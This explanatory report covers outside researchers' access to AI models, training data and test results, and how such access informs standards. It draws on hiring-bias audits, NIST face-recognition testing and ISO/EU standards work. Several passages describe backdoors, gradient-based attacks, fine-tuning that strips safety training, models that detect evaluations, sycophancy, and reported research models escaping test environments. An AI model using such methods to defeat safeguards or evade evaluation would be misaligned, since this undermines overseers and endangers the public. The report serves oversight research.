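# Research access to AI training data, models and tests for standards and oversight

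## What researchers ask to see and who controls it

Research access to AI is the ability of people outside an AI company to examine its models and the evidence about them. Developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, hold almost all of that evidence: the text a model learned from, the model itself, the results of internal tests, and the records of how staff build the system and monitor it in use. Regulators need some of it to write sensible rules, committees need it to write standards (agreed specifications of how to measure, build or manage something), and academics need it to check whether developers' claims are true. In most cases, the developer decides who gets access.

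### From training data to a released model

To build a language model, a developer first collects a very large amount of text from web pages, books, computer code and licensed archives, and filters it. Software then cuts the text into tokens, the small units that the model works with. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. These numbers are the model weights, and a large model has billions of them. They determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. Researchers ask for both the training data and the weights.

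A newly trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. The developer therefore fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Staff save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and test them with question sets, longer tasks on a computer, and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke harmful output. This stage produces the questions, tasks, grading rules, software and transcripts that make up the testing materials. An outsider who has only the final score cannot tell whether the questions were good, or whether some of them were in the training data, a problem called contamination that makes a score misleading.

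Researchers also ask how the company decides which tests to run, what result would delay a launch, which filters to put around the released model, and who reads the alerts when something goes wrong. These processes begin before training and continue for as long as anyone uses the model, including the developer's own staff, who may work with it long before the public does. The evidence is spread across documents, source code and employees' knowledge, so a developer cannot hand it all over as a file.

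### Four levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four levels. It takes three of the names from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box". The last column below applies each level to the same AI hiring assistant, which reads a job posting and a CV and outputs whether to call the applicant.

| Level | What the researcher gets | What it can show about the hiring assistant |
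|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Whether two groups get the same answers |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as output probabilities or some internal activations | How close each decision was |
| White-box | The weights, architecture and internal activations in full | Whether a signal for race or gender inside the model drives the answer |
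| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, internal test results, staff | What happened to real applicants, and at which step |

Each of the first three levels includes the one above it. Outside-the-box access is separate, since a researcher can have every document about a model and still be unable to query or test it. It also varies widely in depth, because both a two-page summary of a model and its complete training records count.

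Black-box access is enough for some tests of the hiring assistant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models for racial bias without needing any developer's permission. The study used about 6,000 real US job postings and pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for the name, one typical of Black Americans and one typical of white Americans. Each model was given 24,024 pairs and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on each profile. Only pairs with differing answers help measure bias. The white-sounding name alone got a "yes" from GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, in 953 pairs, and the Black-sounding name alone in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names, of up to 3.01 points.

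However, a result of this kind depends on what the researcher puts in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first ran a plain test with an instruction not to discriminate and found almost no bias. When they added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. A researcher who ran only the plain test would have passed all of these models. On 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but neither appeared in its written reasoning. Casper and colleagues also worry that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

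Grey-box access would make the measurement more precise. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of the pairs, and researchers who see only "yes" or "no" can't detect any difference in those pairs. If they could also see the probability of "yes", they could tell whether one applicant had come closer to rejection than the other.

With white-box access Karvonen and Marks could get at the cause. They fed a model texts that differed only in race or gender and recorded its activations, the intermediate values that it computes on the way to an answer. At each layer of the model they averaged the activations for each group, and the difference between the two averages gave them a direction, $\mathbf{u}$, along which the model encodes the attribute. While the model processed real CVs, they then moved every activation $\mathbf{v}$ along that direction to a neutral midpoint $b$:

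$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u} \rangle - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

The gap typically fell below one percentage point and always fell below 2.5. This is good evidence that the encoded attribute had been driving the decisions. The method is also a usable fix, although one model lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. But Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to four models whose weights anyone can download. For GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, they could only measure the bias.

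None of these tests involves an actual hiring decision. In a working recruitment service, people and procedures also affect the outcome before and after the software runs, and a disparity can arise at any of these stages. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) is an independent audit of a partly automated hiring system at Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment service. It is based on five years of the service's own decision records, which researchers could not have obtained by querying a model.

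New York City's law on hiring tools, in force since July 2023, requires much less. Employers must publish an "impact ratio", which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group with the highest one. If a tool picks 30 of every 100 women and 40 of every 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't require employers to act on a low ratio, and it lets them judge whether it covers them. Only nineteen audits appeared in its first six months. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, which seems right.

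### Who sees what by default

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) describe an access decision as choosing which group may do what with which part of a model. Five groups matter here.

The public can use a model through a chat interface and read whatever documents its developer chooses to publish. Some developers also release a model's weights, which gives everyone white-box access to the model but seldom access to its training data.

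Most independent academics pay for an API, which lets their own programs query the model thousands of times. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed the access that six developers offered. Many of the APIs allowed some fine-tuning, and OpenAI's showed limited output probabilities, so academics had a little grey-box access. Four of the six developers offered subsidised use on application, with a wait of roughly four to six weeks at OpenAI. Researchers often could not reach the base model (the version before safety training) or examine the filters separately. Most developers were also vague about when a model or its filters changed, so a second team could not be sure of repeating an experiment on the same system. Four developers had suspended accounts that people were using for public-interest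 research.

Evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or review a developer's practices under an agreement with it. They see more, and earlier, usually under strict confidentiality. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors, including the nonprofit METR and the safety company Apollo Research, had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates this practice to GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that until recently outside testing was often limited to the final checkpoint, shortly before release. The two accounts are compatible if "early" means before launch rather than early in training. Either way, these evaluators had little access during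 the months when a developer's own staff were already using the model.

Government testers had official standing but, at first, little access to models. In 2023, five large developers voluntarily agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) test models before release. Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta still released new models without giving it access. Developers reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries. They also complained that the institute had not explained how it would test or how long testing would take. Google and Anthropic later allowed some tests, and OpenAI said in its survey answers that it had worked with both the UK and US institutes.

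Standards committees see the least. Membership normally gives no right to inspect anything, so members rely on published research and what their colleagues share. Some of those colleagues work for developers. The consortium that the US government set up in February 2024 to write guidelines on red teaming and other testing included industry alongside academics, civil society and local government.

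### Where the demand came from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it entirely private. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it through a cloud service that limits what they can do and prevents them from altering or copying it. The aim was to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Commercial developers had their own reasons to favor this arrangement, and it became the normal way to sell a leading model. As a result, outsiders could study only what the interface allowed.

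Bucknall and Trager asked what a model's interface would have to offer to make safety research possible. They reviewed published papers to see what access each had used, and interviewed AI researchers. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get access to a suitable model. Others could report that a model had some ability but could not explain why, because they knew too little about its training. Querying a model was enough for many tests at the time, but interpretability research, which studies how a model's internals produce its behaviour, often required inspecting and changing those internals. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would give trusted researchers output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable model versions, families of related models, and information about the training data.

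In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, addressed the question in a report on AI accountability. According to one chapter, *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the many people and organisations that had sent the agency comments identified lack of access to the components of AI systems as "one of the chief barriers to AI accountability". NTIA wrote that evaluators would sometimes need at least documentation, data, code and models, and might also need to know how a company makes and controls its decisions. It saw a role for government in arranging this access.

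A companion chapter, NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), says that the access researchers need depends on their question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. The hiring studies support this, but they also show that researchers can easily choose the wrong inputs and that finding the cause of discrimination takes more access. The agency also took seriously the risks of lawsuits against researchers, leaks of trade secrets and of the controls that prevent misuse, and exposure of the people whose data researchers examine. To address these risks, it proposed vetting researchers and limiting and monitoring what they see. In a comment to the agency, the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR later split off, offered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as a model because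 it keeps a team of supervisors inside every major bank in the city.

In an August 2024 review, Harrington and Vermeulen reported that leading developers were withholding training data for legal, reputational and competitive reasons, and that none of the six shared information on how people used its models. Their main complaint was that developers controlled their own access programmes, often selected researchers opaquely, and could favour work that matched their priorities or threatened their business less. OpenAI had acknowledged that the outside testers of GPT-4 were disproportionately English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended that someone independent of the developers run the programme.

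In 2026 the leading developers voluntarily began to give outsiders much more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. In September, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), several company leaders promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started on those terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the terms but judged that they fell short of the promise. Developers kept considerable control over what the public would learn. METR could state its main conclusions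 freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

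## How evidence becomes a standard, and whether access is needed

Evaluators working inside AI companies can help a standards committee only if they can publish what they find. Even then, the committee needs the findings in a particular form, because a standard is more formal than a guideline or a company policy. *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a presentation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in defining a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. NIST's own voluntary guidance on AI risk does not meet that definition. Neither does the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which offers evaluators advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,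 a group of nine countries and the EU.

### How a committee writes a standard

Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, which send experts to draft each standard and later vote on it. The table breaks the work into seven steps, using the example of a standard for measuring whether face recognition works equally well for different groups of people.

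| Step | What the committee settles | Can it finish without data from real systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which systems and which question the standard covers | Yes |
| Definitions | What counts as an error, and what counts as a group | Yes, though known failures show which distinctions matter |
| Metric | Which number to report, such as one group's error rate divided by another's | Only on paper: data show whether the number picks up the failures that matter |
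| Test procedure | Which photographs to use, how many, and with what settings | No |
| Threshold | The score at which the system declares a match, or the result that counts as a pass | No |
| Trial | Whether different laboratories get the same result for the same system | No |
| Ballot | Whether the national bodies accept the text | Yes |

The test procedure depends on data because the size of a test depends on how often the system fails. Suppose a system wrongly matches photographs of two different people with probability $p$. The chance that a tester sees no false match in $n$ independent comparisons is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $n$ gives, for small $p$:

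$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the false match rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 comparisons for each group, with no false matches. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100, about 300 per group are enough. A committee that has never seen real error rates can't tell which of these two tests to require.

"Threshold" can mean two numbers. A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operating threshold is the score at which it declares a match. A pass mark is the worst result that a buyer or regulator will accept. Experts can propose either number without testing, but they won't know how many systems would pass, or how many people the errors would affect, until someone has measured real systems.

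A committee can also put a method to the ballot without a trial. At ISO and IEC, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The ballot establishes that the national bodies agree but can't show that the method works, so a method could pass unanimously and still give different results in two laboratories.

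All of this describes a measurement standard, which sets out how to obtain a number. SC 42's best-known product, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management standard. It requires organisations that build or use AI to assign responsibility, assess risks, keep records, and review and improve these procedures. An auditor then checks that the organisation follows them. The standard requires no particular test result, so a company can comply in full even if its model performs badly.

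### The argument that access comes first

Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that standards have to wait for evidence that only access can supply. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Published in September, it is about loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems escape human control. By then many people in the industry were discussing how outside evaluators might verify companies' safety commitments or audit their compliance, which Cotra considers premature.

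The argument is that reducing the risk durably will probably take technical standards that apply to the whole industry, including internationally. To discuss such standards, people need a shared picture of how large the risk is now, what each company does about it, and how well those measures work. No such picture exists. Companies' public claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions. So outsiders should start by producing evidence. They should go in with hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish enough of the evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions.

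Cotra argues that publishing would have three benefits. First, companies would learn from each other. To adopt a competitor's monitoring method, engineers need enough detail to rebuild it on their own systems, and legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share that privately. Researchers at AI companies told Cotra that they read each other's published reports but seldom find enough detail in them. Second, scientists outside the industry could take part in the discussion. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but gain less from moving fast, so they would probably favour different trade-offs between safety and speed. Third, people could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only an overall verdict, readers can't tell whether its investigation was rigorous or lenient.

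The first benefit matters most for writing standards, since a committee can't specify a procedure that only one company knows how to carry out. Cotra supports all three benefits with reasoning and conversations rather than a study, and Cotra's employer conducts the kind of investigation the essay recommends. METR has also found full openness difficult. Its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, described the methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code. Readers could weigh the conclusions, but another laboratory could not have rerun the analysis exactly, which a trial would require.

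In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026), Holz discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Hadfield-Menell and co-authors argue that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and set out 15 regulatory goals for doing so.

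The same paper argues that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for "evidence-based" policy to delay regulation. If outsiders had to see inside AI companies before any rule could be written, a company could delay the rules by refusing to let them in. Governments can avoid this by first making rules that produce evidence, such as duties to report incidents or admit evaluators, because those rules need much less prior evidence than a pass mark does.

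The argument for more access is also stronger for loss of control than for bias in hiring. Much of the relevant evidence on loss of control concerns unreleased models and internal monitoring, which outsiders can't see, whereas academics with paid API access have already produced figures on hiring bias that a committee could use.

### Objections

ISO/IEC 42001 is a fair objection to any sweeping claim that standards require access to models or training data. Nothing in it depends on measurements of a particular model, and organisations can follow it without showing an outsider their weights or training data. A committee can evidently write a management standard from general experience of running organisations.

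A committee can't learn that way whether the procedures reduce harm. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Response to NIST* (2024) found this weakness in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that also works through procedures. A developer could comply while doing little about a serious risk, as long as it documented the risk and judged it acceptable to itself. The institute wanted NIST to add minimum criteria for unacceptable risk. Choosing a threshold for such criteria requires data.

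A second objection is that developers could supply the expertise themselves. They have it, some offer it freely, and a committee that ignored their advice would write a worse standard. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for example, recommends ways of designing evaluations based on the company's experience, and is meant to inform future standards. It observes that many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot answering a user's question.

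But expertise from developers has two limits. A standard has to work for every company's systems, while each company knows its own and, according to Cotra, too little about the others' practices. Developers also choose how to present their own results, and those choices change. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that OpenAI cut the number of attempts behind one mathematics score from 64 to 8 between two models. There may have been good reasons for this, but a committee still needs someone without a stake in the score to check what difference the change made.

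The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, raised another objection in the title of a September 2026 article, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. The article was about how to get useful results from the access that companies had just promised. The title is right, because an evaluator could read internal documents for three months and come away with only an impression.

NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing defines testing as determining a measurable characteristic by a specified and repeatable procedure. Under the outline, evaluators should also consider validity (whether a test measures what it should) and reliability (whether repeating it gives the same result). An evaluator who wants to help a committee should therefore decide on the question and the procedure before getting access, record how cases were selected, report the uncertainty, and secure the right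 to publish all of this. METR's October assessment of Anthropic shows why the right to publish matters, because a committee can't build a procedure on evidence that the company removed.

The Brookings point shows that access alone is not enough, but it does not refute the case for access. In face recognition, access did produce evidence, and a standard followed.

### A precedent: face recognition

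In 2018 *Gender Shades*, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial software for classifying faces as male or female performed poorly on Black women. This influential study did not test face recognition, although people widely cited it as proof that face recognition was biased. A gender classifier sorts one photograph into fixed categories, whereas a recognition system turns each of two photographs into a list of numbers and compares the lists to decide whether the photographs show the same person. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined whether recognition systems had a similar problem.

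The three worked at NIST, which had been testing face recognition algorithms for years. Ninety-nine developers, mostly companies and a few universities, submitted 189 algorithms. NIST ran them on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from four sets of government photographs: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Because the agency held the photographs and knew who was in them, it could check every result. It also saw the similarity scores, so it had what would be called grey-box access for a language model. It did not need the developers' training data.

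The rate of false negatives, which are failures to match two photographs of the same person, usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three. The rate of false positives, which are matches between two different people, varied much more, often by factors of 10 to more than 100. On the immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. However, a number of algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men, though this gap was smaller than the one by race.

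A factor of 100 means that if an operator sets the threshold so that one group has a false match in every 100,000 comparisons, another group may have one in every 1,000. Grother and colleagues stress that nearly all working systems use a single threshold for everyone. Most academic studies had instead compared false negatives at a fixed false positive rate, which hides the gap in false positives, the larger of the two. The NIST team therefore recommended reporting both error rates for each group at the same threshold.

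Results also depended on the algorithm and the photographs. Some highly accurate algorithms for searching a database had no detectable difference in false positives. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses this finding and treats it as a reason to doubt that the technology is inherently biased. The finding is compatible with NIST's main result, that most of the algorithms showed differences. False negatives were higher for Asian and American Indian people in the standardised mugshots, and generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean in the lower-quality border photographs. A committee working from *Gender Shades* alone would have known none of this, and might have written a standard for the wrong task and the smaller error.

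The standard came in October 2024. ISO/IEC 19795-10, from the joint subcommittee on biometrics, sets out how to plan, run and report a test of whether performance differs between groups. The contents list in ISO/IEC (2024) includes the selection of a threshold, the required sample size, the calculation of uncertainty, and the reporting of how an operator manages thresholds. For more than two groups, one of its measures compares the largest error rate with the geometric mean of all the rates. If the groups' error rates are $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the measure is:

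$$D = \frac{\max(f_1, \dots, f_n)}{(f_1 f_2 \cdots f_n)^{1/n}}$$

If three groups have rates of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000 and $D$ is 10. If all groups have the same rate, $D$ is 1. The standard covers how to measure and report such differences, but appears to let buyers and regulators decide how large a difference is too large. It gives no guidance on finding the cause. It also excludes software that estimates gender, so it does not cover the systems that *Gender Shades* tested.

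The final approval was unanimous, according to Biometric Update's *Publication of ISO standard sets up biometric bias tests and measurement*. The editors, Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard, came from the Maryland Test Facility, so professional testers of such systems had a leading part in writing it. Buolamwini and the chief executive of Paravision, which sells face recognition, welcomed the result. In *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved* (2024), Get in the Picture expected other standards, including one for biometric passports, to incorporate the new standard.

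NIST had no power to make vendors submit their algorithms. They most likely did so because a good result in NIST's public reports helped to win contracts, though there is little direct evidence of their motives. The Security Industry Association describes the submissions as voluntary and notes that important US government programmes use the most accurate algorithms. Submitting was also a small burden, because vendors could send a prototype and NIST could measure it without learning how it worked. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, likewise describes the standard as usable without detailed knowledge of a system's algorithms, though the tester does need to know the demographics of the population.

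Large general models differ in ways that weaken the precedent:

- **Correct answers.** Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and NIST had the records. No comparable record shows whether an AI agent would evade its monitors in a situation that nobody has yet created.
- **One task.** All 189 algorithms did the same job. A general model does thousands, and a committee must choose which to test.
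- **Behaviour under test.** A face recognition algorithm doesn't detect an examination and adjust to it. Language models sometimes do, which is the subject of IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.
- **What the vendor risks.** A leading model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and a stolen copy could be dangerous. Few developers would post one to NIST as a vendor might send a prototype.
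- **What lies outside the model.** NIST could measure false matches without knowing anything about a vendor's staff. Loss-of-control risk depends partly on how a company uses and monitors its models, which no test on a government computer would reveal.

The timing is also discouraging, because more than six years passed between *Gender Shades* and the standard, even though the technology was narrow and NIST already knew how to test it. Leading AI developers now replace their models within months. The sequence of steps still applies, however. An independent body obtained working systems from many developers, tested them on data it controlled, and published detailed results before the standard was finished.

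### Where AI testing standards stand in late 2026

NIST is trying to speed up standards development with "zero drafts". It picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects public comments, and writes a thorough draft before a formal committee begins. The pilot covers two topics, testing and the public documentation of models and datasets. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) produced the first full draft on documentation, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, in July. NIST had asked for comments on its testing outline by September 2025, but according to its project page, the testing draft was still at the outline stage at the end of July 2026.

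The testing draft will go to INCITS/AI once it is finished. INCITS/AI is the committee, led by the private sector, that represents the United States at SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the draft and SC 42 accepts it, the usual drafting and voting follow. From then on, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor.

The planned standard will define terms and help organisations choose an approach to testing, but it won't prescribe any tests because NIST thinks the field is moving too fast. Current methods will go in an appendix. Yet NIST's own list of priorities places testing methods and metrics among the topics that are urgently needed and ready for standardisation. It places test datasets and conformity assessment, the process of checking that a product meets a standard, among those that need more scientific work, and interpretability further back still. This implies that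 NIST thinks committees can begin work on methods before there are settled datasets to run them on.

The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate NIST draft on designing tests, the "TEVV-Athlon". TEVV is NIST's abbreviation for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Organisations use the method's four stages to build assessments around their own aims. This may help each organisation, but two companies that design their own tests will not produce comparable scores. The TEVV-Athlon is also guidance from one agency rather than a standard.

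According to NIST's March presentation, SC 42's main work on testing is the ISO/IEC 42119 series, which includes two parts on red teaming. Other projects cover performance metrics for classification and a common data format for reporting AI incidents. The incident format could be especially useful because it would let people compare failures at different companies, provided the companies report them.

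Under EU law, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. The European Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which will now apply in two stages, in December 2027 and August 2028.

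One harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development. The published standard covers quality management, and a committee can finish a management standard like this without measuring any models. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, which prompted most of the debate about access, so no harmonised European standard for testing them was under way. The Commission was instead pointing developers to its Code of Practice, which carries no presumption of compliance.

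The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports a Commission proposal to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines and a fallback for when standards are not ready. Four years is still longer than the interval between GPT-4 and the models of late 2026, and a shorter timetable won't help a committee that is waiting for data.

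A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the European standards, and outsiders can't easily find out who takes part. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, looked into this. According to the European Ombudsman's questions to the Commission, the Commission's position was that the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only among the participants, because of data protection and copyright. The EU's highest court has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but the Ombudsman noted that it has not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. Outsiders therefore can't count how many of the experts work for AI developers, or see what evidence they brought to a disputed clause.

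*EU's AI standards process faces probe* (Law Society of Ireland, 2025) reported that the European Ombudsman had opened an inquiry after a complaint by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman found no maladministration, since the Commission had taken concrete steps to get the standards bodies to improve (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that the Ombudsman had asked for more openness. The American route is easier to follow at the zero-draft stage, where comments become part of the public record.

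The American and European drafts lack several kinds of evidence that committees need, including how much a result changes when another laboratory repeats a test and how well results predict what a model does in real use. Developers have part of this information and their customers have the rest. NIST's outline says that a developer understands its model but may not know how resellers and users apply it, while users know their own needs but lack the developer's technical insight. The outline also warns that training data may be partly or wholly unavailable, or too extensive to review. IAPS says that METR, Apollo Research and the US government's own testing centre have lacked the time and model access for rigorous tests.

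A standard could help close these gaps by specifying what testers must be allowed to see. Evaluators have drawn up their own minimum conditions, called AEF-1, and in 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked NIST for protocols for secure access, such as on-site testing environments. Fryc (2025), in *Comments for NIST's "Zero Draft" on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, made a similar request about the testing outline. Fryc argued that without a clear rule, companies will give auditors little more than the minimum, because sharing costs money and exposes secrets. Fryc proposed training data plus black-box access as a compromise that industry might accept. In July 2026, NIST's published scope for the testing draft still did not mention access.

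## Choosing how deep the access must go

Until a standard specifies how much access a study needs, whoever arranges the study has to decide what to ask for. Deeper access costs more, takes longer to negotiate and exposes more of the developer's secrets, so it makes sense to ask for the least that can answer the question. How much that is depends on whether the answer is in the model's outputs, inside the model or in the developer's records. It also depends on whether the study has to show that something happens or that it doesn't. One harmful reply is enough to prove that a model can produce one, but a model that gives a thousand harmless replies may still be able to give a harmful one.

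### What queries can miss

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on black-box audits, largely because of this asymmetry. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger switches on, because anyone testing the model is unlikely to type the trigger by chance. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how the model will respond to untested inputs. Evaluators who can only query a finished product also can't tell which part of it produced a response. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison, they can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the reply.

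An evaluator with access to a model's weights has more ways to look for failures. The evaluator can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and use them to find an input that makes the model fail. These inputs often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model. Training it on a small number of harmful examples can undo nearly all of its safety training and reveal abilities that its refusals had hidden.

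According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running white-box searches on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. This supports the claim that white-box methods find failures that other methods miss. It also slightly weakens the case for giving evaluators a closed model's weights, since they can sometimes use an open model instead.

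One of the paper's examples concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In it, an evaluator tests whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the evaluator can only collect examples of how the model answers self-described conservatives and liberals. Access to activations also lets the evaluator train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information, which is stronger evidence than a list of examples. But a capable model will nearly always represent what a user has just said, so the classifier will usually succeed. Its success doesn't show whether the model adapts its answers, because a model can represent a user's politics without pandering to them.

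When Google lobbied the EU on the draft AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little of what a model has learned, but its argument doesn't extend to weights and activations.

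*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that black-box tests work on any kind of model, show how the system behaves in practice, and expose the developer to less risk. Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques and did not compare audits that differed only in access. Their argument for deeper access is convincing when an audit has to rule out a dangerous behaviour, but much weaker when it has to show that a hiring tool favours one group, which a black-box test can do.

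### Levels of access and levels of confidence

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines increasingly deep levels of access that companies, evaluators and regulators can refer to. The levels apply to tests of whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

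| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to earlier checkpoints and a version without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; filters that evaluators can switch off | Sensitive topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, a list of safety measures and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
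| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks each token, and the filters' responses | All of AL1, plus detailed methods of internal tests and the settings for tools | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning methods and the filters themselves | All of AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

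Even AL1 gives much more access than a paying customer gets, and companies have not always provided it. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can find obvious problems with existing tests, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

Charnock and colleagues relate the levels to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the code does not define. They interpret AL1 as the code's "best practice", AL2 as its "state of the art" and AL3 as something more innovative. They acknowledge that the code can be interpreted in other ways and that they could consider only publicly known arrangements. As of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access to a closed model, but they judged AL2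 to be clearly feasible for developers.

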